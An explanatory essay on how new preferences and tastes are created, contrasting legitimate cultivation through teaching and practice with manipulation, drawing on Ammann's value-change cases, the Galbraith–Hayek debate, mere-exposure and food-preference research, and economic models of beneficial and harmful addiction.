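# Cultivated tastes and education as legitimate ways of creating new preferences

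## What does it mean to create a preference in someone?

Preference change occurs when a person comes to want, enjoy or care about something they previously did not. Some of it simply comes with age, but much of it is deliberate. Music teachers, parents, priests, therapists and advertisers all try to give people new desires. Most people approve of the music teacher, condemn the brainwasher and have mixed views of the advertiser. Economists and psychologists have studied how new desires form, and philosophers have asked what could justify treating the teacher and the brainwasher so differently when both may leave a person with the same taste.

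A preference is a disposition to choose or favour one thing over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation. A taste is a preference that shows in what a person enjoys. A value is something a person cares about and thinks worth caring about. Someone can have a strong taste for crisps without valuing them, and a lapsed pianist can value practice for years without enjoying it.

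Cultivation means producing a new preference by a process that people generally consider acceptable, such as teaching or practice, while manufacture uses a process that wrongs the person, such as deception or coercive persuasion. A change is legitimate if its process is acceptable, whatever one thinks of the resulting preference.

### Learning, wanting and being made to

Suppose a woman who never went to jazz concerts starts going. She may have learned something about the concerts, she may have come to want the music, or someone may be forcing her to attend. These cases can look alike to an observer.

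Learning can change what someone chooses without changing how much she values each outcome. Suppose she gives a lively evening a value of 10, a dull one −5 and a night at home 3, and thinks a concert has a 40 per cent chance of being lively. The concert is then worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1 to her, so she stays at home. If a friend who knows the band persuades her that the chance is really 80 per cent, the concert is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and she buys a ticket.

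Standard rational choice theory, which most economists use, explains every change of preference between options as a change in information, while fundamental preferences stay fixed. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *A model of non-informational preference change*, grant that this is elegant but point out that it cannot account for changes that come from experience or a psychological shift. In their model, each option is a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which matter to the person. A concert, for instance, has a price, a distance from home, a likelihood of good company, and a way the soloist plays against the tune. A newcomer may rank concerts by price and company alone. Once the soloist's playing starts to matter to her, she will rank the same concerts differently, even if nobody has told her anything new about them. On this view, creating a preference in someone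 means changing which dimensions matter to her.

Force can change what someone chooses without changing what she prefers. A woman who hands her wallet to an armed robber preferred her life to her money before he turned up, and she still does. He changed only the options open to her. This is one reason to think of preferences as states of mind and not just patterns of choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. On a crude version of that view, an audience that claps out of fear is hard to tell from one that likes the band. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, economists have largely not followed Samuelson.

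Over time, though, the line between doing a thing under pressure and wanting to do it can blur. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, describe a range of motives from self-determination theory, a psychological account of how far a person's motives are their own. Duress is at one extreme. Next come things people make themselves do to win a parent's approval, then things they think are worthwhile but don't much enjoy, such as exercising for their health, and then activities that have become tied to other things they enjoy. Someone who joins a football club to get fit, for example, may after a while have friends there and matches to watch, and no longer need willpower to turn up. A child whose parents insist that she practise scales may move through this whole range. So the fact that someone pushed her at the start doesn't show that she doesn't want to do it now, or that it was all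 right to push her.

### Three people who come to love jazz

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann, who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems act as people would want), argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor get in the way of legitimate ones. To show that the distinction exists, she imagines three people who end up in the same place.

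Daniel goes to a jazz concert with a friend who loves the music, and falls asleep. He suspects he has missed something in it, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. At first he struggles to concentrate, but gradually the music starts to sound different to him, and in the end he loves it as his friend does. Elsa also had no feeling for jazz. She joins a cult that venerates it, and the cult uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs on her until she loves it too. Finley had no view about jazz. A recommendation feed, meaning software that picks what each user sees next, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it.

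Ammann expects nearly everyone to find Daniel's change unproblematic and Elsa's objectionable. Since both now love jazz, and loving jazz harms nobody, the objection must be to how Elsa came to love it. Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution gained its power and exercises it. A usurper can govern well and still be illegitimate. In her account, the difference between the two cases is self-determination. Daniel chose the process and could have slowed, redirected or abandoned it at any point.

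Ammann concludes that Finley's case has elements of both legitimate and illegitimate preference change, and she allows that legitimacy may come in degrees. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out looking for anything, and the company that runs the feed earns money from attention, which is a different aim from broadening people's interests. Such platforms can also foster compulsive use.

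This argument relies on intuition, and Elsa's story is a loaded example. Drugging people is wrong whatever it does to their musical tastes, so some of the revulsion may have nothing to do with her preferences. If the story involved only flattery, long meetings and the friendship of people who all love jazz, the verdict would be much less certain. Finley's case is probably more useful for this reason.

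Judging by process also has an awkward consequence, which Ammann accepts. If somebody could press a button and make everyone on earth peaceful overnight, she would have to call the change illegitimate, unless the button gave each person a real say in it. Someone could coherently press it anyway because they think a good enough result can excuse a bad process, but they would still be conceding that the process was bad.

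New values can also stand in different relations to old ones. Ammann separates replacement, development and refinement:

- Anna ate meat, changes her mind about the moral standing of animals and becomes a vegetarian. Her new value has replaced an old one.
- Bob prizes courage and comes to prize compassion as well. He has developed a value and given up nothing.
- Clara took honesty to mean not saying false things, and now thinks it also forbids misleading people with true ones. She has refined a value she already had.

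Refinement looks the easiest to defend, because Clara can explain her new value in terms of her old one, whereas Anna's earlier self might simply disagree with her current one.

Ammann counts a new preference as a real change if the person could have developed a different one. A child who hates violence may grow into a pacifist, or into an adult who thinks only a strong state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Nothing in the child determines which view they will hold. If so, upbringing does more than uncover preferences that were already there.

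One can resist this by saying that people only ever learn new ways to get a few things they have always wanted, so someone who comes to love poetry has just discovered another source of pleasure. Ammann replies that one can posit a deeper, unchanging want behind any change, and that such a flexible theory can't be used to predict whether the poetry lover will go on to like jazz. The reply seems right, but it matters little here. Even if Daniel and Elsa both merely discovered that jazz is pleasant, he did so by listening and she did so in a cult, and the difference between them still needs explaining.

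### Why the result cannot settle the matter

We can't judge the change by whether people are glad of it afterwards, because they look back on it with the preferences it gave them. As long as the cult's influence lasts, Elsa will say it did her a favour by introducing her to jazz, and Daniel will say much the same about his weeks of listening. Their earlier selves are no help either, because Elsa had no feeling for jazz then and Daniel's was dormant.

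The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, shows that an employer's default can create a preference. Suppose Mary's employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She is content and has no interest in switching, but the same would be true if the default were an expensive plan with generous cover. Her satisfaction therefore cannot tell anyone which plan to make automatic. Sunstein recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He still gives Mary's judgment some weight, since a change that people go on to dislike has failed by their own standards. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in life-changing decisions, where a person might be happy whichever way she chose. Fabian and Dold go further and object that if later approval were enough, policymakers could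 manipulate people freely as long as those people eventually approved.

Mary is made up, so her case shows only that approval can follow the change, not how often it does. Plenty of people leave cults and are furious, and their anger is good evidence that something went wrong. Contentment is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong, and it gets weaker the more thorough the change was.

### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that others create

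Economists had already debated part of this question in relation to consumer goods. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that a rich country must keep producing more because its people keep wanting more. He wrote that wants must be "original with" the person who has them if they are to be urgent. Hunger meets this test, since a hungry man doesn't need to be told that he wants food. Many wants in a rich society do not, because people want what their neighbours have and producers pay advertisers to create new wants. Galbraith concluded that wants cannot justify the production that creates them. He compared anyone who uses them that way to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel is turning.

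The economist F. A. Hayek replied in a short 1961 essay, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (DiLorenzo, 2025). He accepted Galbraith's premise but thought it proved nothing. He suggested that the only innate wants are probably food, shelter and sex. People learn to want everything else by living among others who have it, so if learned wants are unimportant, then "the whole cultural achievement of man is not important". Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and some pupils like poetry only because a teacher worked at it, which Hayek's argument implies is not reprehensible.

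Free-market economists were not the only ones to raise this objection. The British Labour politician C. A. R. Crosland, who admired Galbraith's book, also raised it in a 1958 review. He pointed out that governments have to compel many people to go to school and campaign to get them immunised against diphtheria, yet nobody concludes that schooling and vaccines do not matter. He himself had no desire for opera or painting at eighteen, and he was glad that other people had stimulated it.

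This objection defeats Galbraith's claim as he stated it. A want is not a lesser one because it comes from outside a person, and since nearly all wants come from outside, his test would condemn nearly all of them. Galbraith could fall back on the narrower claim that a producer cannot justify making something by citing a want the producer created. But then poetry lessons would need a defence other than pupils' demand for them. Most teachers would answer that poetry is worth knowing.

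Hayek's reply leaves open which outside influences are objectionable, and he comes close to admitting that some are. If a producer really could determine what consumers want, he wrote, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He denied that any producer can. Each competes with all the others, customers choose among them, and the example of friends and neighbours counts for more than any single seller's pressure. That may be fair to the cereal market of 1961. It does not describe Elsa, whose friends and neighbours are all in the cult. It does not describe a classroom very well either. Pupils have to be there, and their teacher has more power over them than any advertiser has over a shopper. Hayek's defence of advertising thus rests on competition, which his best example of harmless want creation mostly lacks. Whatever makes the poetry teacher acceptable must be something else. There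 are four main candidates:

- Consent: the person agreed to the process and knew roughly what it would do.
- Honesty: those who brought the change about did not lie or hide what they were up to.
- Reversibility: the person could stop partway, or back out later without heavy cost.
- Wider capability: the change left the person able to do and be more than before.

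## How do people come to like what they first disliked?

Most people wince at their first taste of black coffee or chilli, and many later seek them out. Much the same happens with strong cheese and atonal music. Psychologists have found several ways such tastes form. Anyone who wants to create a taste in somebody else, whether Daniel's jazz-loving friend or Elsa's cult, has to rely on these.

### Repeated contact

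The simplest way is the mere exposure effect, in which repeated contact with a thing makes people like it more. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) set out to show that contact is enough without any reward or explanation.

In Zajonc's first experiment, 72 people looked at invented seven-letter words on cards for about two seconds at a time and repeated them after the experimenter. Each person saw some words 25 times, others 10, 5, 2 or 1 times, and two words not at all. Zajonc then told them that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad a meaning each one had. He varied which words each group saw often, so that a nice-sounding word could not distort the result. All twelve words got higher ratings after five or more showings than after two or fewer. That would happen by chance about once in 4,000 experiments.

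To test whether people just liked words they had learned to pronounce, Zajonc replaced the words with Chinese-looking characters, which participants only had to look at. The effect appeared for eleven of the twelve characters. He then showed students yearbook photographs of men and asked how much they might like each man. Students gave nine of the twelve men higher ratings when they had seen their photographs more often. Liking grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from one showing to five added about as much as going from five to 25.

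Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, a moderate effect that accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking. Liking usually peaked after 10 to 20 showings, and the effect was weaker in children. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking for things people see tends to rise and then fall as showings accumulate. They did not find this pattern for sounds. The turning point varies a lot. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) report in *Headlines win elections* that about ten showings reliably produce the effect, while 30 or more can reverse it for some kinds of material.

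Boredom is the usual explanation for the fall. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor account in which people first enjoy learning that a thing is no threat and then tire of it, sooner if it is simple. How closely people attend also matters. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner found that people who heard music while doing something else came to like it more as they heard it more often. Those who listened closely to the most realistic pieces liked them more at first and then less. Daniel listened closely, but he went to more concerts rather than just replaying one record.

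The effect does not always appear. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported an experiment that copied the methods of earlier studies with faces and found substantial evidence against it.

A bigger limitation is that mere exposure seems to work mainly on things people have no strong feelings about. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015) had people smell a range of odours over several sessions. Ratings rose for neutral and mildly pleasant smells, but unpleasant ones stayed unpleasant after they became familiar. Repetition can even lower people's liking for bad paintings. So mere exposure can explain how someone grows fond of a tune she had never noticed, but it doesn't explain well how people come to enjoy things they hated.

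In the 1920s Moore and Gilliland played classical and jazz records to students once a week for 25 weeks, and the students came to like the classical records more, but not the jazz. In 1957 Mull found that listeners enjoyed Schoenberg and Hindemith more after hearing them repeatedly. Zajonc thought most early studies of this kind were unreliable, even though they supported his own view that repeated exposure increases liking. Many took place in class, with the teacher running the experiment. Students often gave their opinions aloud, and the teacher had often told them beforehand which pieces he preferred, so they may have been learning to like what he liked.

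### Why contact has this effect

Zajonc's explanation was that animals are wary of anything new and relax when nothing bad happens. He cited a report that a young raven, faced with a camera or an old bottle, will fly to a high perch and stare at it for hours before coming closer. To look for something similar in people, he measured the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with arousal, while they looked at nonsense words. New words produced a large response, which levelled off after seven or eight showings.

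Other psychologists attribute the effect to fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. A face or melody is easier to process the tenth time than the first. In one version of the theory, people enjoy this ease, and in another they mistake it for liking the thing itself. Fluency would explain why pop songs catch on quickly, but it is harder to see how it explains a taste for difficult art. In one experiment in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, 24 students preferred portraits that were easy to process to more challenging ones, and seeing the portraits again did not change this.

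Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, propose instead that people like things that stand out from their surroundings, so liking depends on how often something appears compared with the things around it. They looked back at earlier experiments in which people saw Chinese characters nine times and rated them from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.77 when the other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, and 0.20 when others appeared 81 times. This comparison is only suggestive because it is between different experiments, but they also ran an experiment that varied relative and absolute exposure separately, and only relative exposure made a significant difference. If they are right, playing a child nothing but Bach has a different effect from playing the same amount of Bach among other music.

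Psychologists also disagree about whether people must notice something for repeated exposure to make them like it. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes a 1980 experiment in which Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed shapes for about a millisecond. Participants could not tell old shapes from new ones, yet they preferred the old ones about 60 per cent of the time. In *Exposure Is Not Enough*, de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) hid images by another method and checked on every trial whether participants had seen them. Liking rose only when people were aware of the image. In *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues found, across three studies with 3,623 people in total, that effects were more robust when participants accurately remembered how often they had seen things. The last two findings are mildly reassuring, because nobody can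 refuse an influence they have no chance of noticing. But people can see an advertisement without knowing that it is changing what they like.

### Learning to like a food

People can also come to like a food through its effects on the body, not just through contact with it. Smit and Blackburn (2005), in *Reinforcing Effects of Caffeine and Theobromine as Found in Chocolate*, gave people identically flavoured drinks, some of which contained these two compounds. After several tastings, people strongly preferred the drinks that contained them. People probably learn to like the bitter flavour of coffee in much the same way, because it comes with a lift. The same kind of learning can also destroy a taste, as when someone is sick after eating oysters and then can't stand them.

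Tasting a vegetable repeatedly can help children come to like it. Wardle, Cooke and colleagues (2003), in *Increasing Children's Acceptance of Vegetables*, randomly assigned 156 parents of children aged two to six to one of three groups. Some offered their child a taste of a chosen vegetable every day for 14 days, some received a leaflet and nutritional advice on why vegetables are good for children, and the rest did nothing new. Only the children in the daily tasting group showed clear gains on all three measures: how much they liked the vegetable, how they ranked it against others and how much of it they ate.

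Some children do not come to like a food even after repeated offers. In *Learning to Eat Vegetables in Early Life*, Caton and colleagues (2014) offered artichoke purée between five and ten times to 332 children in Britain, France and Denmark, aged from four months to just over three years. About 40 per cent gradually ate more, and 21 per cent ate most of it from the start. Another 16 per cent were still eating almost none by the fifth offer, and the rest followed no clear pattern. Some of those who refused might have started eating it after twenty offers, but it is not unreasonable for a parent to give up after five.

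These results look better than those with unpleasant smells, possibly because the children swallowed the food, which gave them calories, and because a parent sat opposite them, hoping they would like it. Other people's example also has an influence of its own. Leann Birch (1980) seated preschool children at lunch with several others who preferred a different vegetable. Within four days many had switched to their companions' choice, and the change was still there several weeks later.

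Chilli is a harder case because it hurts. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The Nature and Acquisition of a Preference for Chili Pepper by Humans*, studied people in a Mexican village and students in the United States. Regular eaters still feel the burn and have come to like it, and many prefer a level just below what they would find unbearable. Loss of sensitivity explains very little of this liking. Children in the village began to like chilli at around five to eight years old, after their families had given it to them in small amounts and they had watched older people enjoy it. The village's pigs and dogs ate chilli in scraps all their lives but showed no such liking, and Rozin almost entirely failed to produce one in laboratory rats.

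So contact and calories do not seem to be enough. Rozin proposed that people can enjoy food that sets off the mouth's danger signals when they know it is harmless, much as they enjoy a roller coaster or a horror film. He later called this benign masochism. The pleasure depends on believing that the thing is safe, and people usually get that belief from watching others. This is a real reversal of a dislike, and the eater does not seem to be a passive victim. But people can be wrong about what is safe. A teenager who learns to enjoy the harshness of cigarettes among friends who smoke is going through something very similar.

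### Are musical tastes learned as well?

A sceptic might accept that people can learn to like foods they first disliked and still think that some tastes, especially in music, are innate. Western listeners find some chords, called consonant, pleasant and others, called dissonant, harsh. The ancient Greeks linked consonance to simple number ratios, and many people have assumed that everyone hears these chords the same way.

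In *Indifference to Dissonance in Native Amazonians Reveals Cultural Variation in Music Perception*, McDermott and colleagues (2016) compared how people with different exposure to Western music rate consonant and dissonant chords. The Tsimane, a people in the Bolivian Amazon with little such exposure and no tradition of singing in harmony, rated the two kinds of chord as equally pleasant. Residents of Bolivian towns and cities preferred consonance, and Americans preferred it more strongly. The Tsimane could tell the sounds apart, and like Americans they disliked rough, grating noises and preferred laughter to gasps, so their ratings did not come from misunderstanding the task or failing to hear the difference.

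This is good evidence that the preference for consonance is at least largely acquired. It doesn't show how people acquire it, because a child in Boston hears consonant chords constantly and also hears them at parties and in lullabies, so either familiarity or pleasant associations could explain the preference. Biology may still contribute, since everyone in the study disliked roughness. But the evidence undermines the idea that a music teacher interferes with a natural taste, because other people have already partly shaped a Western child's taste in chords before her first lesson.

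### From a passing interest to a lasting one

Nobody comes to love algebra by looking at it 25 times. Hidi and Renninger (2006), in *The Four-Phase Model of Interest Development*, describe how an intellectual taste develops, drawing on earlier research:

1. Something in the surroundings catches a person's attention, such as a film about volcanoes. Hidi and Renninger call this triggered situational interest.
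2. The interest lasts because the situation supports it, for instance through a project with classmates (maintained situational interest).
3. The pupil starts to return to the subject by choice and to ask questions of her own (emerging individual interest). She has begun to value it.
4. She pursues it over years, looks for answers herself and keeps going when it is frustrating (well-developed individual interest).

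Other people do most to support an interest early on, and the pupil does more later. The interest can fade or return to the previous phase if that support ends too soon. The model fits Daniel well, since his friend's invitation caught his attention and he then did the listening himself. It is more a way of organising findings than a tested law, though, and many interests surely skip a phase. Knowledge also makes a subject more rewarding, which economists treat as a return on accumulated skill.

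The third phase matters most for legitimacy because the pupil now asks her own questions. Unlike repetition alone, this lets her discover things about the subject that her teacher did not plan for her to find, including reasons to dislike it.

### When rewards backfire

Parents often offer children a prize to get them to like something sooner. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973), in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, found that a promised prize can reduce an interest that already exists. They chose nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. During free play one to two weeks later, children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing with the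 pens, compared with 17 per cent for those who got nothing and 18 per cent for those who got the surprise. The usual explanation is that the children who expected a reward came to see drawing as something one does for a prize.

Psychologists then argued for decades about how generally rewards reduce interest in an activity. Cameron and Pierce concluded in a 1994 meta-analysis that rewards do little harm overall. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, pooled 128 experiments and found that expected tangible rewards reduced how much people chose to do the activity later. The drop was 0.40 standard deviations when the reward was for taking part and 0.28 when it was for doing well. Praise raised later activity by 0.33. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) replied that the harm mostly appears with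 tasks people already enjoy, and that rewards can increase interest in dull ones.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since both accept that promising a child prizes for something she already enjoys can spoil it. A vegetable she dislikes gives her little enjoyment to spoil, and a trial by Cooke and colleagues (2011), *Eating for Pleasure or Profit*, supports this. It involved 422 children aged four to six, some of whom tasted a disliked vegetable on twelve days and received a sticker, praise or neither. Liking rose in all three groups, and the stickers did no damage. Three months later, only the children who had received stickers or praise were still eating more of the vegetable. It may therefore be defensible to bribe someone to try something once or twice, though bribing them to keep doing something they love looks foolish.

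### The teacher and the advertiser

Advertisers use nearly all of these mechanisms. In a 1963 experiment that Zajonc describes, women saw slides of nonsense syllables and then chose between boxes of nylon stockings with the syllables printed on them as brand names. They tended to pick the brand they had seen more often. Zajonc also remarked that advertisers rarely rely on repetition alone and prefer to show their product beside something attractive. People then learn to like the product by association, much as they learn to like coffee through the lift it gives them. Celebrity endorsements work through social example.

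Repetition can also affect more serious choices, such as votes. Pfister and colleagues asked people to follow share prices through 40 pages of an invented newspaper, which also carried headlines about two politicians, Smith and Jones. One name appeared far more often than the other. In a mock election afterwards, people tended to vote for the name they had seen more, unless the news about that politician was clearly bad. These voters had no other information and nothing at stake, so repetition should matter much less in real elections. In a field experiment that Pfister and colleagues cite, following a politician's tweets for a month made people feel warmer towards the politician but did not change their votes.

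Good teachers and manipulators can change people's tastes through the same mechanisms. A teacher may encourage students to ask their own questions, but a cult that wants someone to love jazz would also want her to spend her evenings investigating its history, and video game companies work hard to make players curious. Influence that people don't notice can also be harmless. A mother who sings her baby the same lullaby every night shapes the baby's taste in music without the baby knowing, and nobody thinks she has wronged the baby. A teacher who plays Schoenberg to a class ten times and a company that plays a jingle ten times both rely on the fact that people tend to like what they hear repeatedly. An objection to the company therefore has to rest on something else, such as what it hides from its listeners or whether they can switch the jingle off.

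## How do economists explain a taste that grows with use?

Some economists describe a growing taste as a fall in price, whereas psychologists describe it as a change in the person. Economists usually assume that people value each extra unit of something less than the one before. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall noted that good music seems to break this rule, because the more of it a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. He answered that the rule holds only while the person's tastes stay the same.

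Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, thought that appealing to a change in tastes explained nothing, because an economist can account for any behaviour that way and then stops looking for a cause. They proposed to treat tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. An apparent change of taste must then come from a change in incomes or prices, including implicit ("shadow") prices.

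### Music as something the listener produces

In their model, people do not buy enjoyment. They set aside time and produce it themselves, much as a cook produces dinner from groceries. A listener's satisfaction U depends on the music appreciation M that she produces and on everything else she consumes, Z:

U = U(M, Z)

This function stays the same all her life. Her ability to produce M changes, because it depends on the time t she spends and on her music capital S:

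M = M(t, S)

Music capital is the training and experience that help someone get more out of an hour of music. It is one kind of consumption capital, the economist's name for accumulated skill and experience that make an activity more rewarding. It grows out of past listening and education, E, so in her third year of concerts

S₃ = h(M₂, M₁, E)

An addiction is beneficial if past appreciation adds to capital (∂S₃/∂M₁ > 0, and likewise for every other past year) and harmful if past use reduces it (∂S₃/∂M₁ < 0). Stigler and Becker's example of a harmful addiction is heroin, where each high makes the next one harder to reach. By "harmful" they mean only that past use reduces capital, and they add in a footnote that such an addiction need not hurt anyone else or be unwise.

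Suppose that appreciation equals hours times capital. A listener spends 2 hours on music in each period, starts with capital of 1, and gains a tenth of each period's appreciation as new capital. In the first period she produces 2 × 1 = 2 units of appreciation, which raises her capital to 1.2. In the second she produces 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 units, which raises it to 1.44. If she instead lost a tenth of each period's appreciation from her capital, both her capital and her appreciation would fall over time.

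| Period | Capital (beneficial) | Units from 2 hours | Minutes per unit | Capital (harmful) | Units from 2 hours | Minutes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 60 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 60 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 50 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 75 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 2.88 | 42 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 94 |

By the third period the music lover gets 44 per cent more from the same two hours, although her tastes have not changed. The person with the harmful habit gets 36 per cent less, and would need more than three hours to get back to 2 units.

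Minutes per unit are not the whole price, because listening now also saves time later. Stigler and Becker write the full price, which they call the shadow price, as

π = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of the listener's time, MP is the extra appreciation that another hour brings, and A is the value of the time she will save in future. For a harmful addiction the price is w/MP + A. In the example, an extra unit of music takes 60 minutes in the first period, but the capital it leaves behind saves about 10 minutes in the second period and 8 in the third, so its full price is about 42 minutes. An extra unit of the harmful good also takes 60 minutes in the first period, but its full price is 94 minutes. Someone who foresaw this might never start, which is one reason Stigler and Becker give for people avoiding heroin.

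In this example the full price of music doesn't fall, although Stigler and Becker argue that it tends to fall while people are young and then simply assume that it falls throughout life. By the second period an extra unit takes 50 minutes and saves 8 later, and by the third it takes 42 and saves nothing, so a listener with perfect foresight gives up about 42 minutes every time. The full price falls only for someone who ignores later savings or counts them for less. A different formula for the growth of capital could restore the fall, but the model does not guarantee it.

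The idea of music capital is still useful for thinking about how a society passes on its tastes. In *Demand*, a survey of research on arts audiences, Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette point out that someone with more initial taste for classical music can still end up preferring pop because she hears pop and never classical. They conclude that governments should subsidise acquiring the taste rather than consuming art. But in Ateca-Amestoy's model, from *Cultural capital and demand* (2007), parents pass cultural capital on to their children, and a one-off gift of free theatre tickets to schools has no long-run effect. Only a lasting change in ticket prices or incomes shifts the level at which families settle.

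### Can price tell music from heroin?

Stigler and Becker claim that how people respond to price shows which kind of addiction they have. Economists measure this response by elasticity, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. Demand is elastic if the figure is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

Suppose skill lowers the price of music appreciation, measured in listening time, by 10 per cent. If the listener then wants 20 per cent more appreciation, her hours rise to 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times what they were. If she wants only 5 per cent more, they fall to 0.945 times. Her listening time therefore grows only if her demand for appreciation is elastic. With heroin, past use raises the price of euphoria, measured in heroin. If that price rises by 10 per cent and the user cuts his euphoria by only 5 per cent, he needs 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 times as much heroin.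 If he cuts it by 20 per cent, he needs less than before. Heroin use therefore grows only if demand for euphoria is inelastic. If a habit is growing, a high elasticity would thus suggest a beneficial addiction and a low one a harmful addiction. On this view, a tax on cigarettes mostly takes money from smokers, whereas a tax on concerts would mostly reduce attendance.

Becker himself weakened this test eleven years later. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that long-run demand for addictive goods of both kinds tends to be more elastic than demand for other goods. A lasting price rise reduces use a little at first, which weakens the habit and reduces use further. Most of the elasticities they cite for cigarettes are between 0.4 and 0.5, and estimates based on their own model give about 0.6 in the long run. Those figures are still below 1, so cigarettes would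 count as harmful under the test, but on many estimates so would theatre. Lévy-Garboua and Montmarquette report that most studies of live performance find inelastic demand, although several find that demand for cinema is elastic. Their own study of theatregoers found an elasticity close to 1, rising to 1.47 among the most experienced.

They also give reasons to distrust the low figures for the arts. Many studies calculate the price by dividing revenue by the number of seats, which mixes up price and quality, since people pay more for better seats. Better data could fix that. A harder problem is that the test concerns demand for appreciation, which could be elastic even when demand for tickets, which the studies measure, is not. Stigler and Becker describe a way to estimate the elasticity of demand for appreciation, but it requires all present and future costs to rise by the same known percentage,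 which seldom happens. The test is therefore hard to apply properly, and it gives odd answers when applied to ordinary prices.

### The theory of rational addiction

Becker and Murphy also gave the theory a more exact form. By "rational" they mean that people follow a consistent plan to get the most satisfaction over their lives, not that their plans are admirable. Satisfaction at any moment depends on current consumption c of the addictive good, on other goods, and on a stock S that sums up past consumption. Leaving aside any deliberate effort to shed the habit, the stock changes at the rate

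dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. If δ is 0.2 a year, a stock of 100 loses 20 a year, and the person must consume 20 a year to keep the habit where it is.

A good is addictive for a person if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. It isn't enough that past use makes present use more rewarding, because past use can also raise the full price of carrying on. Near a steady level of consumption, and in simpler letters than Becker and Murphy use, the condition is

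(σ + 2δ) × a > b

Here σ is how heavily the person discounts the future, a is how much a larger stock raises the reward of one more unit today, and b is how quickly further additions to the stock become more damaging or, for a good habit, less valuable. The same good can be addictive for one person and not for another. If a is 1 and b is 0.3, the left side is 0.45 for someone with σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, so the good is addictive for her. If the effects of past use wear off more slowly, with δ = 0.1, the left side falls to 0.25 and the good is not addictive. For a more impatient person with σ = 0.15 and the same δ of 0.1, the left side is 0.35 and the good is addictive again.

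The condition applies to jogging and religion as well as to drugs. Whether a habit is beneficial or harmful depends instead on whether the stock raises or lowers the person's satisfaction and earnings. Impatient people tend towards harmful habits because they give little weight to the future damage, while patient people tend towards beneficial ones because they give weight to the future reward.

When past use increases present desire strongly enough, there is a threshold of past use below which a person tends to give the thing up and above which they tend towards heavy use. Becker and Murphy use this to explain how a temporary event, such as pressure from friends in adolescence or service in Vietnam, can leave someone with a permanent addiction. A parent who makes a child practise the piano for two years may be hoping that the child will be past the threshold when the pressure stops.

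The theory also predicts that people will respond to expected changes. If smokers learn that cigarettes will cost more next year, they should smoke less now, because a smaller habit will then suit them better. A short-sighted smoker would wait for the price to change. As evidence of foresight, Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person in the United States had fallen by 34 per cent eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. This suggests that many people considered the long-term harm, though growing disapproval of smoking may explain some of the decline.

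### Paying people to start

Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, tested whether a temporary payment can start a lasting habit. They recruited 120 students at the University of Chicago and gave them all a leaflet on the benefits of exercise. Forty had no further task. The other eighty got $25 for visiting the university gym once in the following week, and half of those could then earn another $100 by going at least eight times in the next four weeks. The researchers counted visits using students' card swipes at the gym door.

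In the seven weeks after the payments ended, students eligible for the $100 went to the gym more than twice as often as those with no task, and the gap did not narrow. Students paid for a single visit behaved much like those with no task. The increase came entirely from people who had been going less than once a week.

To test whether the extra money had simply given the students more free time, Charness and Gneezy ran a second study at the University of California, San Diego. They paid everyone the same $175 for attending three meetings and varied only whether students had to visit the gym zero, one or eight times in a month. They recruited 168 students and dropped 12 who missed meetings. Again, only the group required to make eight visits kept going more often, and its members' weight, waist size and pulse improved relative to the other groups. The students who changed probably had little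 interest in exercise beforehand, like the children offered stickers for a disliked vegetable, so a reward had little interest to undermine.

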